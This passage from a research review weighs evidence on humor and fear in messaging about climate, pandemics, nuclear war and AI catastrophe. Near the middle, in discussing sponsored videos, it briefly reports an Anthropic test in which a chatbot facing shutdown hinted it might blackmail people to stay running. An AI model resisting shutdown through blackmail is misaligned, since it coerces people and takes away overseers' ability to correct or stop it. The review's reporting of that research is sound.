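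The most positive figures in the field come from people who made comedy rather than watched it. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had 30 environmental studies students create their own skits in climate comedy workshops. Afterwards, 90 percent reported feeling more hopeful and 83 percent felt more committed to action, according to Pullano. Those percentages represent 27 and 25 students, who were judging an activity they had just taken part in. The workshops may well have been good for them, but the figures don't show that their skits would persuade an audience.

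### Reaching people who would not watch a lecture

Comedy's greatest advantage should be in attracting viewers, since many people who would never watch a climate documentary will watch a talk show. In almost all of these experiments, however, researchers chose the video and asked participants to watch it. This design can measure how a video affects viewers but not how many people would choose to watch it.

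In work from Skurka's group, *Choose your own emotion* (2022) examined what predicts which emotional climate messages young adults select. A newer article, listed in Skurka's 2025 curriculum vitae, studied how the influence of emotional climate appeals depends on whether exposure is forced or chosen. Researchers can compare the two directly by randomly assigning some people to a video and letting others pick. If people who pick the funny video respond to it more strongly than people who have to watch it, forced exposure underestimates comedy's effect on the people who would normally choose it. But if the people who pick it were already convinced, it may do little to change their views.

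A funny video that persuades a smaller share of its viewers than a serious one can still prompt as much action if enough people watch it. Suppose a serious video persuades 10 percent of its viewers to write to a representative and a funny one persuades 2 percent. If 1,000 people watch the serious video, the funny one needs 5,000 viewers to produce the same 100 letters. Comedians can sometimes reach that many people easily. According to Inside the Greenhouse, a tweet in which the rapper Lil Nas X proposed reversing climate change by getting everyone to "just vibe" drew more than 230,000 likes and retweets. But he was already famous, and even a large audience produces no letters if nobody in it is persuaded to write.

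Humor can also help by reaching uninterested people when the joke contains a fact. National Geographic describes an experiment with a comedy segment in which the science presenter Bill Nye and 96 other scientists drown out three people who doubt global warming. Viewers became more likely to think that scientists accept human-caused climate change, which made them more certain that warming is happening. The effect was strongest among people least interested in science. The joke depends on the lopsided numbers, so anyone who gets it also learns roughly how many scientists agree. This fits the meta-analysis, in which humor improved knowledge more than any other outcome.

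Getting such viewers to act is much harder. Skurka, Eng and Oliver offered participants a link to learn more about protecting the environment, but only 23 of 1,507 clicked it, too few to compare the funny video with the others. The videos included a call to "take action" but didn't name an action or give any reason to think it would work.

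## Pandemic memes and cartoons about AI

Many of the jokes people see about a danger are captioned pictures that they scroll past in seconds. Two experiments tested such posts, one about COVID-19 and one about AI, and both received favorable press coverage. In each, people who enjoyed the posts gave more encouraging answers. But the main difference between everyone who saw jokes and everyone who saw a serious version was that those who saw jokes were in a better mood.

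### Memes in the first winter of the pandemic

In *Consuming Memes During the COVID Pandemic*, Myrick, Nabi and Eng (2022) tested whether memes help people cope with stress. They collected more than 100 real memes and had 120 people rate how funny, cute and realistic the memes were (Myrick, *Can Funny Pandemic Memes Help Get You Through COVID-19 Related Stress?*). They then ran the main experiment online in December 2020 with 748 people in the United States.

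Each participant in the meme groups saw three memes. Some captions were about COVID-19 and others were not, and the pictures showed young or old humans or animals. According to The Conversation's *Go ahead, enjoy your memes*, the comparison group read plain text that gave the general idea of the memes without being funny.

The memes improved people's mood. Meme viewers averaged 4.71 on a seven-point scale of how calm, content and amused they felt, compared with 3.85 for the others. But the two groups did not detectably differ in anxiety, stress about COVID-19 or confidence in their ability to cope. Myrick was not surprised, since reducing stress about a pandemic would take "a lot more than a few cats," she said in Penn State's *Viewing memes online increases positive emotions, helps cope with pandemic*.

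That headline's claim that memes help people cope is based on an indirect effect. People in a better mood felt more able to cope, so the researchers infer that memes raised people's confidence by improving their mood. Other effects may have canceled this gain. People who found the pictures cute felt less able to cope. Memes also prompted less thought than plain text, and people who thought less about what they saw were less confident. The mood effect is also uncertain, because people who were already coping well may have been more cheerful for that reason.

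People who saw memes about COVID-19 reported less stress about the pandemic than people who saw other memes. They also thought more about what they had seen, which may have let them mentally rehearse ways of coping. But the difference in stress could arise partly because the other memes made people more stressed. Suppose stress averaged 4.0 among people who read plain text, 4.0 among all meme viewers, and 3.9 among viewers of COVID-19 memes. Viewers of the other memes would then have averaged about 4.1, so half of the gap would come from those memes raising stress.

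### Coping with a danger and reducing it

Myrick and colleagues measured coping efficacy, the belief that one can handle the stress of living with a danger, rather than response efficacy, which concerns reducing the danger. Even a clear gain in confidence would therefore not show that memes make people more likely to act.

Two hypothetical neighbors live below an unsafe dam. One jokes about it and sleeps well, so she has high coping efficacy, but the dam is as likely to fail as before. The other lies awake, and she may demand an inspection or be too exhausted to do anything.

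A fatalist can also have high coping efficacy if, as Hayes and Clerk suggest, giving up on an outcome relieves fear. In the extended parallel process model, a joke that only soothes people is a means of fear control.

During the pandemic, coping and protection overlapped more than they do for most dangers, because the main precaution, staying home, was stressful. People who could bear months at home were more likely to stay there. Myrick suggests looking at a few memes before reading distressing news, so that people can stay informed without being overwhelmed. This could help with any long-running threat, but the experiment did not test it or measure any outcomes related to precautions or public policy.

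A joke's effect may also depend on what the audience already believes about the remedy. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication*, a systematic review of 32 studies, includes only five that measured attitudes. In one of them, humor's effect on attitudes depended on perceived efficacy, and in another on how severe the crisis was.

### A scientist's cartoon about AI

The second experiment tested how telling a joke affects the person who tells it. Alexandra Frank, a doctoral student at the University of Georgia, published it in 2025 with Michael Cacciatore, Sara Yeo and Leona Su. They showed 2,212 US adults a screenshot of a Twitter conversation started by a fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon. Devon's post included a cartoon that, according to Physics Today's *Humor helps convey science, study suggests* (2025), was about the difficulty of designing AI systems that account for human behavior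 and error.

Participants saw one of four versions. One had no jokes, one used anthropomorphism (giving human traits to objects or animals), one used mild satire and one combined the two. The funny versions also carried the hashtag "#funny," which some participants may have taken as a cue for how to react.

The type of humor had only a small effect on mirth, explaining 1.3 percent of the variation in how amused people were (η² = .013). Even the version without jokes scored 4.22 out of 7, perhaps because it still had a cartoon. One kind of joke added about 0.3 points and both added about 0.5, so the experiment compared a mildly amusing post with slightly more amusing ones.

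People who scored one point higher on mirth liked Devon, the scientist, 0.48 points more on average, and agreed 0.46 points more strongly that the conversation was a legitimate and appropriate source of science information, both on seven-point scales. JCOM's *Can a Joke Make Science More Trustworthy?* (2025), a news item from the journal that published the experiment, concludes that humor can make scientists more likable and their information seem more reliable.

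The same statistical models also show an opposite effect. Among equally amused people, those who had seen a funny version liked Devon less and considered the conversation less legitimate. Adding the two effects gives the overall difference between each funny version and the one without jokes.

| Difference from the version without jokes | Anthropomorphism | Satire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirth | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.53 |
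| Liking, through mirth | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Liking, apart from mirth | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| **Liking, overall** | **−0.04** | **−0.04** | **−0.07** |
| Legitimacy, through mirth | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| Legitimacy, apart from mirth | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.33 |
| **Legitimacy, overall** | **−0.17** | **−0.05** | **−0.09** |

All six overall differences are negative, but each could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 0.2 points, so the jokes did not detectably help or harm Devon's standing. These figures do not support Physics Today's picture caption, which describes the comical post as rated higher for legitimacy than the humorless one.

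If the associations are causal, a joke has to be fairly funny to make people like the speaker more. Apart from its effect through mirth, a single joke lowered liking for Devon by 0.19 points, so it would need to raise mirth by about 0.4 points to offset that (0.4 × 0.48 = 0.19). The jokes in the experiment raised it by 0.32. This fits Frank's comment to JCOM that humor helps scientists "only if people think they're funny."

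The associations may not be causal, though. People who liked Devon for some other reason may have found the jokes funnier. Frank and her colleagues tested whether the type of humor affected mirth through liking or legitimacy. They found that it didn't, and took this as support for their view that mirth comes first. But the test would find no effect whenever jokes leave average liking and legitimacy unchanged, as the table shows they did, so it can't rule out that liking Devon made people more amused.

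The jokes did not clearly increase willingness to share the post, either. *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, by Yeo, Su and colleagues, analyzed how willing the same participants were to like, retweet or share it. Each extra point of mirth was associated with about 0.6 points more willingness, and the association was stronger among people who generally enjoy humor. At the same level of mirth, participants were again less willing to engage with the funny versions than with the serious one. For a person with an average taste for humor, the overall differences from the serious version were about −0.05 for anthropomorphism, +0.05 for satire and +0.18 for both combined, and all of these could be due to chance.

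Frank and her colleagues also warn that a funny speaker could gain unearned authority. Participants knew almost nothing about Devon beyond the title "Dr." and the researchers' description of Devon as a scientist. If a cartoon and a few playful comments can make such a person seem legitimate, someone with no expertise could use the same method to push an anti-science agenda. The concern is reasonable, but this experiment provides little evidence for it because the jokes did not raise Devon's average rating.

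The study provides even less evidence about warnings of catastrophe. Participants answered in September and October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, when many of them had probably given AI little thought. The joke was about self-driving cars, the added comments mentioned job losses, and the satire was deliberately gentle. The study also did not measure whether the post changed how dangerous people thought AI was or what they were willing to do about it.

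### Harsher satire

A comedian who mocks AI companies or the officials who regulate them will probably be harsher than Dr. Devon. Two experiments on renewable energy suggest that harshness is risky for a scientist. Adetola's *Satire in Science Communication* describes one in which Isabelle Freiling and her colleagues played podcast-style clips about geothermal energy to nearly 800 people. Harsh satire made the message less credible, while gentle satire neither helped nor hurt. Participants who found the message more credible were also more willing to use or share the information.

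Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, tested gentle and harsh satire on 723 people. Those who heard satire perceived more aggression than those who heard a clip without satire, and people who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less.

Freiling points out that audiences may expect scientists to be neutral, so the same joke could work differently when a comedian tells it. This matters for AI outreach, which often uses professional comedians. They have less scientific credibility to lose by joking, but they also add less credibility to a warning.

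### Jokes and worry about AI

DIZH's *Humour in Science Communication* (2025) reports a Swiss experiment in which Sabrina Kessler and Valery Wyss tested professionally produced comedy videos about AI and related topics on 282 people. Participants found the funny versions more entertaining but learned no more from them. Participants without a particular affinity for science considered the versions without humor more trustworthy.

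Worry, fear and skepticism about AI fell after viewers watched the videos, regardless of how humorous they were, so the jokes can't explain the decline. A more likely reason is that the videos explained an unfamiliar technology in a friendly way. This is a problem for campaigners who hope that any accessible video about AI will make people more concerned, although these videos were not meant as warnings.

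Humor may also reduce perceived risk while it attracts attention. Bunquin (2025, *Funny, Felt, Familiar*) examined 1,025 science videos on TikTok and found that humor was one of three features consistently associated with more engagement. Bunquin then ran an experiment with 610 people aged 18 to 25. Videos that borrowed heavily from memes were funnier, and people who found them funnier perceived less risk. The link between funniness and perceived risk is only a correlation, but it suggests that a funny warning may reach more people and be taken less seriously.

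As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested jokes about catastrophic AI risk. Newer research on AI warnings has used serious material, such as the packet of "Doomsday" articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

A useful experiment would give people the same warning with or without jokes, and with or without a specific action to take. It would measure perceived risk, fatalism and whether people wrote to a representative. It would need about 1,300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the gain in activism intentions after the funny nature video.

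### Comedy shows and sponsored videos

Campaigners have used comedy about AI without such evidence. The AI Risk Network's *Last Laugh* (2025) is a panel show in which host John Sherman and three stand-up comedians joke about AI. Its five episodes from August to November 2025 covered AI boyfriends, billion-dollar job offers for engineers, Elon Musk's estimate of the odds of an apocalypse and why Roombas are round when rooms are square. The descriptions of two episodes link to a page for taking action on AI risk, and one of them tells viewers to contact their elected leaders. This at least gives viewers something to do, which the climate comedy videos mostly did not. The podcast listing gives no audience figures.

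Other comedy about AI is only partly about danger, or not about catastrophe at all. Arizona State University's *Surviving AI* was a half-hour set by the comedian Shane Mauss, followed by a panel discussion and bluegrass music. The Royal Institution's *Comedy vs AI* (2026) describes a show in which Garrett Millerick competes with an AI clone of himself to find out whether comedians will become obsolete.

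Sponsored videos have a much larger documented audience, though most are not primarily comic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how AI safety groups pay or train established online creators, including science educators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required that 60 percent of their content in that period deal with AI's effects on society.

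These groups turned to creators to get more views. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 200 times as many views from one paid collaboration as from everything on its own channel.

| Video | Views by spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |
| One paid YouTube collaboration with ControlAI | 1.6 million |
| An episode of the science show *SciShow* sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
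| The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary | 5.8 million |
| A video about an Anthropic experiment on the channel *Species* | 10 million |

View counts are evidence that a video got attention, but not that it persuaded people, because viewers may stop watching early, disagree or have been worried already. Hank Green, who hosts *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us," though he takes the opposing views seriously. Some of his regular viewers may well trust that opinion more than the episode ControlAI paid for.

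The *Species* video shows that a view count can reveal little about a message. Its subject is a test in which a chatbot facing shutdown hinted that it might use blackmail to stay switched on. According to its creator, Drew Spartz, the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper. The new title brought in millions of people, but it can't have made the video any more convincing.

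Campaigns could measure persuasion by running a video as an advertisement in randomly chosen districts and comparing how many constituents contact their representatives there and in other districts. Counting clicks on a link below the video would be easier but less informative, because some people who click would have written anyway.

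## The nuclear war film The Day After

About 100 million Americans watched ABC's television film *The Day After* on November 20, 1983. The film showed what a nuclear war would do to people in Kansas and Missouri. ABC and the film's critics publicized it for weeks beforehand, which gave researchers time to survey people before and after the broadcast. They found that people thought more about nuclear war afterwards and expected it to be worse, but hardly changed their minds about what the government should do.

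### A film without a remedy

*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how ABC made the film and how Americans received it. The film's characters include a surgeon, airmen from a missile base and a farming family preparing for a wedding. After the missiles strike, squatters kill the farmer, his daughter falls ill from radiation, and the dying surgeon weeps in the ruins of his home. No character takes a political position or explains how anyone could have prevented the war, which makes the film a doom message. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that it would leave viewers hopeless without addressing the question "how do you prevent such a catastrophe?"

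Americans already had reasons to worry, since the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany and the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner in September. But many had also heard of the nuclear freeze movement's remedy, which was for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that fall voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Support averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983.

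Supporters and opponents of the freeze both expected the film to move the public. Activists obtained advance copies and organized viewing parties, while the publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria." Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, cleared their schedules for the following day to help distraught viewers.

### What changed after the broadcast

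Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more on people's minds. They thought they were less likely to survive one, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would join antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

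This result fits poorly with the extended parallel process model, which predicts avoidance when a threat seems larger and efficacy falls. Steyaert's *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), a study of 63 students, similarly predicted that viewers would become less willing to act because the film offered no way to remove the threat. One explanation for the opposite result is that most people already disliked the arms race, and the film reminded them of it. The loss of efficacy may also have been too small to outweigh the reminder.

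The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also measured the film's effects. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that the viewers they studied spent more time thinking about nuclear war and that some worried more. Both effects were strongest among less educated viewers. People also became more pessimistic about shelters, food supplies, medical care and the chance of rebuilding the country. But those who had read newspaper articles about nuclear war or discussed it with others also thought about it more, so some of the change probably came from the publicity.

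Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the same changes in people who had not watched the film. For example, if viewers' scores on a seven-point scale of how often they thought about nuclear war rose from 4.0 to 4.6, and nonviewers' scores rose from 3.8 to 4.3, watching the film would account for only 0.1 of the viewers' 0.6-point rise. The other 0.5 could reflect publicity about the film or unrelated news, such as the Soviet Union's withdrawal from missile talks three days after the broadcast.

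Even the remaining 0.1 might not be an effect of the film, because people chose whether to watch. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch and that watching had no effect.

The extra attention didn't last, either. According to Fiske, it faded after several weeks.

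### The shift in opinion that did not come

Fiske cites 14 reports that the film did not change views on nuclear policy. Nine were conference papers or unpublished manuscripts and two were news stories, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. But the researchers asked different questions of very different samples, from single classrooms to the whole country, and kept finding no change in policy views. Steyaert's small study is a partial exception, since its viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards.

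*Before and after The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) did the most to rule out other news as an explanation, by using random national telephone surveys from before and after the film on the same evening. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change, but President Reagan gained support, which the researchers call a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. ABC may have contributed by interviewing Secretary of State George Shultz straight after the film. Shultz called nuclear war unacceptable and said the administration wanted fewer weapons. But surveys on one evening can't detect slower changes or the effect of the weeks of publicity beforehand.

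Support for a nuclear freeze was already so high that only a minority remained for the film to persuade. This doesn't explain why opinions on defense spending, which divided Americans much more evenly, also stayed the same.

The studies reached different conclusions about efficacy. Fiske concluded in 1986 that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense that they could influence matters of war and peace, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak found a decline. Their methods may explain the difference. A researcher who compares viewers with nonviewers after the broadcast will miss any decline that the publicity caused in both groups. Schofield and Pavelchak could detect such a decline because they followed the same people over time, but they couldn't separate it from the effects of other news.

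Few people did anything that required much effort. ABC's switchboards received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck reports that the White House needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske reports no flood of mail or calls to the White House, Congress or the press. People did contact antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The panic that opponents had feared did not occur, and hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet.

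### Why most people did little

Fiske's review drew on more than 50 studies of how Americans thought about nuclear war. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about a third. Around 70 percent of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most seldom worried about it, and most never wrote to an official, gave money or signed a petition.

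Fiske (1987) argues in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* that this is not surprising, because people respond to most political issues the same way. Activists differed in thinking about nuclear war more and having a strong sense of political efficacy. Survivalists, who prepared to live through a war, also thought about it a lot but had different beliefs about what they could change.

| Group | Can citizens prevent nuclear war? | Can people survive it? | Typical response |
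|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Probably not | No | Support a freeze but do nothing more |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Write to representatives or donate |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Build shelters and store food |

Survivalists were fatalistic about nuclear war, but they believed they could prepare to survive it, so they stored food instead of campaigning. In a 1983 survey by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, activists considered nuclear war more likely than the general public did, but also more preventable.

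In 1986, the psychologists Wolf, Gregory and Stephan examined these beliefs using protection motivation theory, a forerunner of Witte's model. Both predict action from beliefs about severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy. According to Fiske, people had stronger intentions to act against nuclear war when they thought it both severe and likely. Among people who believed that political action works, those who felt politically capable also had stronger intentions. *The Day After* mainly addressed severity. It made nuclear war look worse, but most studies found no change in how likely people thought it was, and the film included nothing about political action.

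These links between efficacy and activism are correlations, and activism may also create efficacy. Someone who helps win a town vote has new evidence that campaigning works. The University of Connecticut dissertation came closer to testing cause and effect with an experiment comparing frightening, informative and efficacy-building messages. Men were less likely to act after the frightening message than after either of the others, while women were more likely to act after it. In a published account of the work, McClenney attributes this to a learned "macho" response in men. Averaging the results for men and women could hide both effects, but this is a single experiment, and the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

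In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued that most people failed to act because they were "psychically numbed," rather than apathetic or openly afraid, and that frightening them further would only deepen the numbness. Fiske doubted that most people were suppressing terror. She thought that they were not thinking about nuclear war, and that doing nothing was reasonable for someone who believed that one citizen could not affect the outcome. Fuld and Nevin's *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War* (1988) also traced inaction to the sense that individual action doesn't matter.

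If people were numb, as Sandman and Valenti argued, a frightening film should have made them withdraw. If they were merely inattentive, as Fiske argued, it should have made them think about the issue for a while and feel more inclined to act on it. The results for *The Day After* fit Fiske's account better, although the loss of efficacy and the more passive feelings give the numbing theory some support. Sandman and Valenti could also reply that the film was a weak test because it was less frightening than people had expected.

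### The living-memory argument

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of human extinction do not mobilize the public, and extinction was the weakest AI theme in their message tests. *The Day After* looks like a counterexample, because they believe it affected public opinion and nuclear policy. They respond that people in 1983 could relate nuclear war to their own experience, whereas nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and many millions of people in Europe and Asia had lived through the devastation of the Second World War.

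The audience studies do not support the claim that The Day After changed opinion on policy. Schofield and Pavelchak found stronger intentions alongside a weaker sense of efficacy, not a wave of activism, although Trippenbach and colleagues cite their study as evidence that the film mobilized people.

The film's audience was also American, and few American civilians had lived through the bombing of a city. When researchers asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content ("utter destruction") as concrete content. Although most Americans had heard of Hiroshima, the answers focused more on ruined buildings than on human suffering, whereas Hiroshima survivors described almost nothing but the suffering.

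Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from The Day After. This is some evidence against the idea that memories of the Second World War made the film effective, since it should then have affected older viewers most. A viewer who was five in 1945 was 43 when it aired. The evidence is not conclusive, because older viewers may have had less to learn. Older generations were also somewhat more willing to accept the use of nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that remembering the war turned people against these weapons.

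In a 1970 study, viewers of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film about the actual bombings, became more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but their policy preferences did not change. *The Day After*, a fictional film set in Kansas, had much the same effects.

None of these studies asked viewers about their own memories of war, so the argument could still be right about public opinion before *The Day After* was broadcast. Memories of 1945 may help explain why so many people already feared nuclear weapons and supported a freeze. A campaign about AI can't count on that kind of prior concern.

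### What the freeze movement added

The freeze movement predated the film and had held its largest rally 17 months earlier. It grew out of a proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, who told Time in *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people." Most Americans distrusted the Soviet Union, and a bilateral freeze was something they could support without wanting their own country to disarm alone. Cortright (2022) reports in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that in 1980 the proposal won 59 percent of the vote in three Massachusetts districts that also voted for Reagan.

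Nuclear freeze organizers gave supporters a clear demand and tasks they could finish, such as collecting signatures or bringing a resolution to a town meeting, while *The Day After* gave viewers neither. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. A resident who voted for it knew what she was asking for and could see that her neighbors agreed, which plausibly strengthened both response efficacy and collective efficacy.

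Nuclear freeze groups began preparing for *The Day After* in late summer. They wrote discussion guides and pressed for advertisements with the phone numbers of local organizers. Timing was important because interest would fade within weeks, but ABC refused to air an advertisement for one antinuclear phone line during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film is set. Nobody compared towns that had organized events with similar towns that had not, so it is unclear how many new activists these efforts recruited.

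The film may have mattered more through its effect on Ronald Reagan than through its effect on the other 100 million viewers. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After, rethinking war and nuclear weapons* (2023) interviews David Craig, whose book credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed." Yet he went ahead with the missile deployments in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. Reagan had also been saying in public since April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war. He started shortly after senators introduced a freeze resolution, which suggests that the freeze movement influenced his language before the film existed.

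Wittner and Cortright both credit the movement with pushing Reagan toward the arms agreements of his second term. Cortright has a stake in this conclusion, since he directed the disarmament group SANE in the 1980s, and the agreements also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. But the administration took the movement seriously enough to form an interdepartmental group to campaign against the freeze and to send officials around the country to argue their case.

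A concrete demand also makes failure easy to see. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, the Senate rejected a similar one, and Reagan won reelection in 1984 against a candidate who supported the freeze. Sandman and Valenti attributed the campaign's rapid growth in 1982 to the realistic hope it gave people, but wrote that much of that hope had gone within three years. Some supporters had turned to other approaches, and others had stopped campaigning.

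## Articles and talks warning that AI could be catastrophic

*The Day After* showed a catastrophe and no way to prevent it. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (short for "existential risk"), Johanna Roniger describes an experiment on whether warnings about AI work better with or without a hopeful element. She ran it as a master's student at Oxford in 2023, when hardly anyone had studied the question.

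### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful article, one that moved from fear to hope, or none. All three articles, even the hopeful one, said that AI was advancing rapidly and warned that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they got out of control. The fearful article covered only these risks, while the hopeful one also highlighted promising efforts to reduce them.

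| Outcome | Effect of the articles | Associated feelings and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Largest after the fearful article, then the mixed, then the hopeful | Higher with fear and with the article's credibility |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Higher after all three, with no significant difference between them | Higher with fear, credibility and the belief that regulation works |
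| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Largest after the fearful article | Higher with fear, lower with hope |
| Intentions to learn more and start conversations | Slightly higher after the fearful and hopeful articles | Higher with both fear and hope |

In the control group, 2 percent of people rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27, and the margin of error is less than 4 points. The article also cut the share who answered "extremely low" to a third of the control group's level, so it affected some people who would otherwise have dismissed the danger.

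Fear explained most of this effect, but readers also found the fearful article less credible, which kept their risk estimates from rising further. A more frightening warning may therefore lose some of its added effect because fewer readers believe it.

Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. More frightened readers supported the agency more, but average support was highest after the hopeful article. According to Roniger, readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which made up for their weaker fear. This fits the health experiments, in which information about response efficacy strengthened fear appeals.

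The three articles did not differ significantly in their effect on support for regulation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the claim, made in an automatic summary posted below the study, that hope creates more support than fear does. With about 300 people per group, the margin of error for comparing two articles is about ±0.16 standard deviations, so the hopeful article could raise support somewhat more than the fearful one or slightly less.

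The results for the pause suggest that the best tone depends on a campaign's goal. A reader who learns that people are making progress on safety may trust a regulator to manage the rest and see less need for a pause. But Roniger randomized only which articles people read, not their feelings or beliefs. People who already favored regulation may have been more willing to believe that it works, and people who already supported a pause may have been more likely to feel afraid.

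It was her first study of this kind, and she acknowledges that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. She wrote all three articles herself, with only one for each tone, so differences other than tone could have affected the results.

The audience for these warnings has also changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. An article that surprised liberal readers in 2023 might now repeat what many of them already think.

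### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. He then took questions.

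*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey results from 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended the event. They answered the same questions before and after it, and their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of attendees did not change their answer.

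| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most. None of their answers fell, as some should have if they had been guessing. The drop among self-described experts comes from just two people.

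These attendees had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and they were already much more worried than most people. Before it began, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a 2023 national poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after the talk. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it.

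*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) used a similar before-and-after design with 500 people online, who read news articles or watched videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos raised it more than articles did. This study also had no control group, but together the two studies make it fairly likely that a single warning can raise risk estimates, at least for a few minutes.

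Neither shows whether people became more fatalistic. Attendees answering the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention," so it measured only how likely they thought disaster was if nobody intervened. Fatalism also depends on how likely they think disaster is if people do intervene.

Suppose two attendees both start by putting the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if companies proceed and 40 percent if governments intervene. After the talk, one raises only the first figure, to 70 percent, and so sees much more reason to act. The other raises both figures to 70 percent, which makes him a fatalist. Kestin and Soares would have recorded the same answer from both. A second question about the risk if governments intervened could have distinguished them.

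The share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent. This is weak evidence that they had not become fatalistic, since people who had just concluded that nothing would help would have little reason to agree more strongly. Some might still do so to show how serious they thought the problem was.

### The "Doomsday" articles

The result closest to a loss of efficacy comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which Betty Li Hou and her colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. They also gave one group excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. One excerpt compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for "immediate, proactive measures."

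The 97 people who read this "Doomsday" packet and passed a comprehension test became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing AI systems can prevent harm. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they did not, were about 147,000 for societal impact and 37 for safety testing.

Confidence in testing as a remedy, a form of response efficacy, fell after the reading, but the warning may not have caused the fall. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and every participant got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions described harder tasks for testing, confidence would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. The result for societal impact doesn't have this problem because that question stayed the same.

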